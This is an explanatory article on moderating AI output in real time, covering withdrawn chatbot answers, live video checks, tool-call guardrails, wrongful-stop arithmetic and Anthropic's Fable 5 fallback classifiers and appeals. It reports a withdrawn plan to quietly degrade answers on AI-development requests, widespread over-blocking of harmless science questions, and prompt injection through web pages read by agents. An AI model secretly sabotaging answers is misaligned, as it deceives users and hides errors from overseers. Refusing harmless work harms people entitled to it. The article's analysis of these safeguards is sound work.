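Some answers that DeepSeek displayed and then deleted still became public. DW, the German broadcaster, asked it whether Taiwan was a country and received an answer that described Taiwan as operating like an independent state. DeepSeek removed the answer within seconds, but DW still had the text and published it. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre* describes a user's screen recording of an answer about the man who stood in front of the tanks. The recording showed both the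 answer and its removal, which was more newsworthy than the answer alone would have been.

Withdrawal can also remove a lot of harmless text. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test in which the organisation asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. Several scientists' names appeared, but the whole list vanished when the chatbot reached "Liu", the start of the imprisoned writer Liu Xiaobo's name. A server that had held back even a few words could have dropped that name and kept the rest.

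Deleting text after it has been shown still has some use. People read far more slowly than models write, so a quick deletion can remove most of the text before the user reads it. It also removes the text from the chat history, where someone else using the same device might have found it.

Deleting harmful text after it appears helps users who don't want it, such as a child who asks an innocent question and gets a sexual answer. It does little against a user who wants the text and expects the deletion, because they can record the screen.

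### Generated speech

Spoken replies reach the user more slowly than written ones. People speak at about 150 words a minute, while a model that writes 80 tokens a second produces 3,600. If a voice assistant writes its answer as text and then converts it to speech, one second of writing gives 24 seconds of speech. A classifier can check the text well before the user hears it, without making the user wait longer. The operator only has to keep the unspoken part on its server, or be able to make the user's device discard it.

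Some models produce speech directly and could imitate a real person's voice, which a transcript wouldn't show. In 2024, OpenAI addressed this with a classifier that ended a conversation if the model's voice strayed from an approved one. Checking the voice is easier than judging what it says, because the operator knows in advance what the correct voice sounds like and can compare each stretch of audio with it. The classifier would not react to a dangerous answer spoken in an approved voice.

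Other tools that work for text don't transfer easily to audio. Yu and colleagues point out that harmful sound can unfold continuously without clear sentence boundaries, so SentGuard would need a different way to divide a reply. Both of Azure's streaming modes cover text only. Microsoft also exempts audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text, from its content filter, so a developer who uses Whisper to transcribe what users say has to check the transcript separately.

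### Runway's live video

Runway, which makes AI video generators, used to check the user's prompt and any pictures that came with it, generate the video, and then check the result before showing it. This doesn't work for a model that shows the video while generating it, because the user sees each scene before the final check. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes the system that Runway designed and tested to prepare for releasing such models.

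Runway still checks the input first, but has to do it faster, because a user who expects live video won't wait long for it to start. If the input passes, the user watches the video as the model generates it. Meanwhile, the system sends frames to a classifier and halts the stream if the classifier finds a problem. When the video ends, Runway checks it as a whole before the user can download or share it, since a frame that looks harmless alone may be harmful in context.

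The frame classifier is CoPE-B, made by the company Zentropi. It builds on a Google model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which only 3.8 billion are active in each pass. It therefore runs about as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model but can use the knowledge stored in a much larger one. A check takes less than 0.5 seconds on average.

McDowell puts the exposure at less than a second in one passage and less than half a second in another. The longer figure is more believable, because the half second covers only the check. The exposure also includes the wait until the system samples the next frame and the time to stop the stream, and some checks take longer than the average.

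In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content. Borderline prompts were more likely to pass, and some produced brief glimpses of prohibited material, such as a woman's nipples in McDowell's example, before the stream stopped. The post gives some support for the design but little evidence of how well it works, because it doesn't report the number of tests, the share that led to a glimpse or how often the system stopped a harmless video.

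Runway calls its frame check "synchronous" moderation because it runs at the same time as the stream. AWS uses the word for moderation in which the user sees nothing until the check is over. Runway's check is asynchronous in Azure and Bedrock terminology.

Runway could prevent most of the glimpses by holding every frame back for a second. But a user steering a live scene would see each change a second late, which would defeat much of the purpose of generating video live. The final check doesn't require this tradeoff, because nobody is waiting for the next frame. But it controls only the official copy, and a user who has recorded the screen already has another.

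### When half a second is too long

A half-second glimpse of nudity does little harm to an adult who typed a suggestive prompt. Much of the text that operators want to stop is also harmless in small amounts. The first ten words of a scam email are useless to a scammer, and an insult cut off midway loses some of its force. In these cases the harm grows with length, so cutting the output off quickly prevents most of it.

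Other harms are complete almost immediately. A password or a home address fits into ten tokens, and a person who has seen it once can write it down. A classifier can't detect the leak until those tokens have been generated, and if they are shown as they are generated, the user has already received them. Only holding the output in a buffer helps, which is why masking in Bedrock requires the synchronous mode.

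A system should never produce sexual images of children, even if it hides them from the user. Runway therefore compares everything users submit with databases of known abuse material and runs a separate classifier to find material that isn't in them. Those checks have to come before generation, because a frame check can only limit how long such an image stays on the screen.

The risk of showing output before cutting it off also grows with the audience. In a private session, one person sees it briefly, and that person usually asked for something close to it. If a streamer broadcasts the same generated video to 10,000 viewers, half a second is enough for one of them to capture an image and post it.

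### Actions that nobody can withdraw

To send an email, an AI agent writes a structured request known as a tool call, which names the tool and gives the recipient, subject and text. The developer's application reads the call and carries it out. The operator can still stop the agent after that, but the email has already been sent.

AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* explains that, in one common setup, a guardrail (Amazon's content filter) evaluates the model's ordinary text but not the details it writes into a tool call. The filter would check the sentence "I'll send that now" but not the email itself. It also skips the results that tools return, so a web page with hidden instructions for the agent could reach the model unchecked. Developers have to add their own checks for both tool calls and results.

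In one respect, a tool call is easier to check than a reply. The application can't send an email until the model has finished writing it, so the classifier always judges a complete request. Delay also matters less because nobody is reading along. A 2-second check would disrupt a chat but adds little to an hour-long agent task. For a payment or a deletion, the application can wait much longer for a person to approve it.

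Cases are harder when harmless steps add up to a harmful result. Many agents routinely read customer files and send emails, but an agent that emails a customer file to a stranger has leaked it. The check before the email is sent needs a record of the earlier step and of what the user asked for, because the user may have wanted that email sent.

Developers can also choose tools that let people undo or cancel an agent's actions. People have time to restore files if the agent can only move them to a recycle bin, and an agent that can only save emails as drafts needs a person to send them. A payment system can hold a transfer for an hour so that someone can cancel it. These limits slow some tasks down, but they still work when the classifier misses a problem and a person notices it later.

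## Wrongful stops, fallbacks and appeals

Harmful material is rare on most services, so most of what a classifier stops can be harmless even if the classifier seldom makes mistakes. The operator may offer people stopped by mistake an answer from another model or a review by a person, or may offer them nothing.

### Why most stops can be wrongful

In this illustration, a model writes a million replies, 10 of which are harmful. The system stops 500 replies (0.05%), including 95% of the harmful ones. The 0.05% flag rate comes from Anthropic's trial on real traffic, and the other figures are invented.

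> correct stops = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
>
> wrongful stops = 500 − 9.5 = 490.5
>
> wrongful share of all stops = 490.5 ÷ 500 = 98%

The classifier lets through more than 99.9% of the harmless replies, yet its mistakes outnumber the harmful replies by about fifty to one.

The share of stops that are wrongful depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all replies that are harmful. If 200 of the million replies were harmful, the same 500 stops would include 190 correct ones, and 62% would be wrongful. When harmful replies are rare, raising the threshold can still leave most stops wrongful. With 10 harmful replies in the million, a threshold that removed nine-tenths of the wrongful stops but lowered the share of harmful replies caught to 80% would produce 8 correct stops and 49 wrongful ones, so 86% would still be wrongful.

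These mistakes are rare for an average user. Someone who asks 20 questions a day would see one about every 100 days. But they mostly affect people whose work is close to a forbidden subject, so a chemistry teacher might see one every week while a novelist might never see one.

A wrongful share of 98% doesn't prove that the threshold is wrong. If p is the probability that a reply is harmful, M is the harm done by missing a harmful reply and W is the harm done by a wrongful stop, then stopping the reply makes sense when:

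> p × M > (1 − p) × W, or p > W ÷ (W + M)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful stop, the operator should stop anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the replies it stops near that threshold will be harmless. That may be acceptable to keep someone from making a weapon, but it would be absurd for swear words, where the two mistakes are about equally bad and the threshold should be near 50%.

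Live video adds a very large number of checks. In a second illustration, with all figures invented, a platform has 100,000 streams live around the clock and checks each one every second:

> 100,000 × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 billion checks a day

If one check in a million raises a false alarm, the platform gets 8,640 false alarms a day, or six a minute. If broadcasts average four hours, the platform carries 600,000 a day and would wrongly cut up to 1.4% of them. The real share would be lower, because consecutive frames look alike and one confusing stream can set off many alarms.

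Reviewing a day's alarms at one minute each would take 144 hours, so the platform would need 18 people working eight-hour shifts. A large platform can afford that, but its reviewers might still miss a real attack among the false alarms, as Rosen warned after Christchurch.

### Claude Fable 5's first months

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it knew would stop many harmless requests. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but has more safeguards. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

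Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that the company expected to block some harmless requests at first.

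Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, although Fable 5 answered the question normally soon afterwards.

Companies that test AI models complained instead that they could not tell what they were measuring. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected their results. Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The safeguards interrupted about 35% of the long tasks that make up another test, Agents' Last Exam. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

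These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 5%. Tests of advanced models include difficult science far more often than ordinary conversations do. The 5% is also an average, so a programmer might never see a fallback while a biologist sees one in every session.

### Sessions and queries

Anthropic's 5% counts sessions, while the 0.05% from its earlier trial counts queries. It is tempting to divide one by the other and conclude that Fable 5's classifiers stepped in a hundred times as often. But a session can contain many queries, and a single flag is enough for the whole session to count. If every session had 20 queries and flags fell at random, the earlier rate would affect this share of sessions:

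> 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^20 = 1.0%

The difference would then be fivefold at most. With 100 queries in a session, as a coding agent might make, 0.05% per query comes to about 4.9% of sessions, and the difference almost disappears. Neither figure is a good estimate, because flags don't fall at random, but the two figures show how much the comparison depends on session length. The two systems also covered different subjects, since the earlier one looked only for help with weapons.

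A count of flags can also understate the effect on the user. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays with the weaker model after a fallback unless the user switches back. A single flag on the third of 20 questions may therefore result in the weaker model writing 18 of the answers.

### Narrowing the classifiers

Anthropic initially tightened the safeguards by adding a new cybersecurity classifier when it restored access to Fable 5 in July, after suspending it in June. It acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

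In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to describe permitted uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The company also checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those that could serve good or bad purposes). So Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer most of the biology requests that the launch version of the classifier had passed to the weaker model, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory results.

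Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic illustrates the problem this causes researchers with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A toxicologist using Fable 5 for similar work today would get the weaker model.

In its safety document for Fable 5.1, Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a block on a use that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, blocking a legitimate toxicologist isn't an error if the classifier is meant to block that kind of request. The toxicologist still loses the better answer, so a falling false-positive rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer harmless people are being stopped.

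Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The 85% figure probably refers to the August improvement again. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that the interventions were one reason its users wanted to depend less on Claude.

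Even so, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. It keeps strong safeguards for both subjects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two support pages, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, give the details for other recent models:

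| Model | Offensive cybersecurity | Dual-use biology | Some work on building large language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to an Opus model |
| Opus 5.5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | Falls back to Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 5 |
| Opus 5 | Falls back to Opus 4.8 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | No fallback |

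The classifiers scan all of the model's input, including files, search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without typing anything suspicious, for example by attaching a long report with one paragraph about a virus. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, but may have trouble working out what to remove.

### After a reply stops midway

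A developer who uses Anthropic's programming interface has to handle these stops in software. When a classifier stops a reply, the response includes the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five categories: cybersecurity, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and other harms. The category can be empty, so an application that checks only for a category will miss some refusals.

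If the developer has not set up a fallback, Anthropic advises discarding any partial text. If there is a fallback and the reply is streamed, the text already sent stays in place, a marker shows where the first model stopped, and the fallback model continues from there. If the application instead requests the complete reply at once, Anthropic leaves out the partial text and the fallback model starts afresh.

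Continuing is faster, and the reader doesn't see text vanish from the screen. But any harmful words shown before the stop also stay on the screen. The second model receives only the text of the partial answer, not the reasoning behind it, so it may have to finish an argument without any record of the intended conclusion.

After a plain refusal, the refused request stays in the conversation and the classifier checks it again every time, so even a later request for a pancake recipe would be refused. Anthropic therefore tells developers to remove or rephrase the refused turn, or clear the conversation. With a fallback this isn't necessary, because for about an hour the interface keeps a record of which model took over and sends later requests straight to it. But one false alarm can then leave the user with the weaker model for the rest of the task.

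A stop causes more trouble when it interrupts a tool call. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that an application cannot read a tool call that is cut off midway, because the end of the structure is missing. They advise developers to drop it. Repairing it could be dangerous. If the model was asking to delete the folder "anna/old-drafts" and the stop came after "anna", a program that added the missing brackets and ran the call would delete the whole "anna" folder.

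An agent that starts again from the beginning after a stop might repeat tool calls it had already finished. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a retry that continues from the partial output without rerunning calls already completed on Anthropic's servers. Developers also have to set up a fallback for every agent in a team, because only the agent that receives the refusal changes models. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user still gets a refusal.

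Customers may have to pay for a wrongful stop. If a response is stopped midway, Anthropic charges for everything the model read and wrote before the stop. In June it didn't charge for requests that its classifiers blocked before the model had written anything. It now charges for them in the categories for biology, competing AI models and reasoning extraction, to discourage people from probing the safeguards on a large scale. Anthropic chose these categories because it measures few false positives in them, but a biologist stopped by mistake pays for both the refusal and the second model's answer.

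### Fallback, refusal or a quietly worse answer

A fallback is usually better for the user than a refusal. In Vals AI's tests, Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when the weaker Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and 56% when every refusal counted as a failure. On the company's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score by only about 0.2 points, because few of those questions triggered a classifier. The fallback thus preserved most of the value for scientists, the people most affected.

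A fallback also lowers the appropriate threshold. Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a refusal, which gives a threshold of 1%. If getting a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad as getting none, the same formula gives 0.2%. A good fallback therefore makes each mistaken flag less harmful, but it also justifies and encourages flagging many more harmless requests. This helps to explain why Anthropic could release Fable 5 with such broad classifiers.

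The weaker model also has to be safe enough to answer. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. That is less alarming than a success against the stronger model, provided the weaker one can't give dangerous help. For attempts to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic recommends letting the refusal stand, with no fallback.

With Fable 5, Anthropic also tried a third approach, only for requests for help with developing advanced language models. The safeguards would make the answers worse without the user's knowledge, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

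Secrecy helps the operator. A user who sees a refusal learns where the boundary is and can reword the request until it gets through. If the user gets a poor answer instead, they may just think the model is bad at the subject.

But an honest user could also spend days building on a bad design or conclude that an idea doesn't work. The user has no reason to complain, so the operator won't hear about its false positives and can't correct them. Even people the policy never affected can now suspect sabotage when they get a disappointing answer about machine learning. Understanding AI reported that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that behaved this way "categorically misaligned".

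Anthropic ended the secrecy the day after the launch. Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* quotes the company telling WIRED, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic then routed these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. It kept the restriction, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop that too.

Users of Anthropic's apps can turn off automatic switching. The conversation then pauses after a flag, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This suits people who would rather rephrase a question than continue a long piece of work with a different model.

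### Appealing against a cut stream

On livestream platforms, a wrongful stop can bring a penalty that outlasts the broadcast. YouTube usually gives a warning for a first violation, and then a first strike, which blocks the channel from uploading or streaming for a week. A second strike within 90 days blocks it for two weeks, and a third terminates the channel. Creators can appeal strikes. In October 2025, YouTube said that creators whose channels it had terminated could appeal for a year, after which some could apply to start a new channel.

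Twitch suspends accounts for 1 to 30 days, or indefinitely for serious violations, and takes appeals through an online portal. If a channel's own moderators ban a viewer from its chat, the viewer has to ask that channel to lift the ban, and the channel may not accept such requests. The moderator who imposed the ban may also review the request.

Published reversal rates give a rough idea of how often appeals succeed, and the most informative come from YouTube in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its reviewers from working and it let software remove more videos without them. YouTube removed about 11.4 million videos that quarter. Creators appealed against about 325,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed about 50% of those, up from about 25% in the previous quarter.

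These figures are old, and they cover all videos, most of which were uploads rather than live streams. They also don't show how many removals were wrongful. YouTube reversed about 1.4% of its removals, but creators had appealed fewer than 3% of them. Some creators who didn't appeal knew they had broken the rules, and others may have thought an appeal was hopeless or not worth the trouble.

YouTube expected its software to make more mistakes that year, so it generally gave no strike for a removal that no person had reviewed. A livestream platform could likewise let software cut a broadcast in half a second but leave any suspension to a person, since nobody needs to decide on a penalty that fast.

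A successful appeal can remove a strike and restore the recording, but not the live audience. If a platform cuts off a two-hour charity broadcast after 20 minutes, with 2,000 people watching, an appeal that succeeds the next day won't recover those viewers or the donations they would have made. A one-week suspension may also end before anyone decides the appeal, although clearing the strike still matters because strikes add up.

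In the first minutes after a stream is stopped, a fast review is worth more than a thorough one. The platform could show viewers a waiting screen while a reviewer looks at the footage, instead of closing the page. If the reviewer restores the stream within a minute or two, most of the audience may still be there. The platform could notify those who have left that the broadcast has resumed.

A stopped AI reply is much easier to repair than a stopped live stream. The user can edit the message and try again within seconds, and an answer that arrives a minute late is usually just as useful. However, attackers can also edit and retry, and they are more patient than most honest users.

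An individual review is harder to get. People who use Claude can report a wrongful block through a feedback button, and Anthropic uses these reports to improve its classifiers, but it doesn't promise to decide each case. But in an email published by Fintable (2026), Anthropic invites security professionals it has approved for fewer restrictions to submit the details of a suspected false positive, and promises that its team will "review the specific block".

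### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to an explanation and a review. When a platform removes or hides a user's content, or suspends the user's account or payments, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts, the rule the platform applied, whether software detected the material or made the decision, and how the user can challenge the decision.

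The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, so the platform can't leave it entirely to software. The law requires a timely decision but sets no fixed deadline. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. That body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for very complex cases.

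Platforms must also publish how many complaints they receive, how often they reverse a decision, and how accurate their automated systems are. The complaint-handling duties don't apply to small companies, generally those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in yearly turnover.

These rules help someone who was wrongly banned far more than someone whose live event the platform interrupted. Six months is ample time to complain about a strike, but none of the deadlines is nearly short enough to save a broadcast. The act also covers material that users provide and a service stores. A chatbot's own reply doesn't fit that description well, so a user can't rely on the act for an explanation when a classifier cuts that reply off.

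### Making wrongful stops rarer or cheaper

A warning before a stream is cut lets a streamer who has only left some music playing turn it off and stay live. But a 30-second warning adds 30 seconds to the exposure window, so it would be the wrong choice for a stream showing an attack or the sexual abuse of a child.

The harm involved determines whether a person should confirm a cut before or after it happens. Waiting a minute for a reviewer is reasonable when the software suspects a banned symbol on a T-shirt, because showing the symbol for another minute makes little difference.

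The operator can also use several thresholds. A stream scoring 0.3 might stay out of recommendations until someone has looked at it, one scoring 0.6 might go to the front of the reviewers' queue, and the software might cut only those scoring above 0.95. All three thresholds would be lower for more dangerous categories. Anthropic similarly sets its safeguards separately for each model and subject. Biology questions don't trigger a fallback in Opus 5, for example, because Anthropic considers it less capable than Fable 5 of the long research tasks that worry the company most.

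Verified access considers who is making the request, whereas all of these measures judge the material. A request for working attack code is much less likely to be malicious if it comes from a security company that has proved its identity, so the operator can allow it without needing a better classifier.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers three levels of access. Defence Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals with a paid account, who must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access, for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, is open only to organisations and limited to 75 users each. Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

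The company aims to decide first-level applications in two days and second-level applications in two weeks, though demand has slowed the second level. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of recent work, so a good new firm may have to wait.

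Verification also makes approved accounts a target, because an attacker who steals one gets its permissions. Anthropic therefore requires strong login protection, and it normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. Some activities remain forbidden at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. A classifier may also still block work that approved users are allowed to do.

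A similar programme for the life sciences gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for their own research. It does not help a student who wants to understand a toxicology paper but does not belong to a laboratory. That student has to rephrase the question, accept the weaker model's answer, or hope that the next version of the classifier will not block the question.
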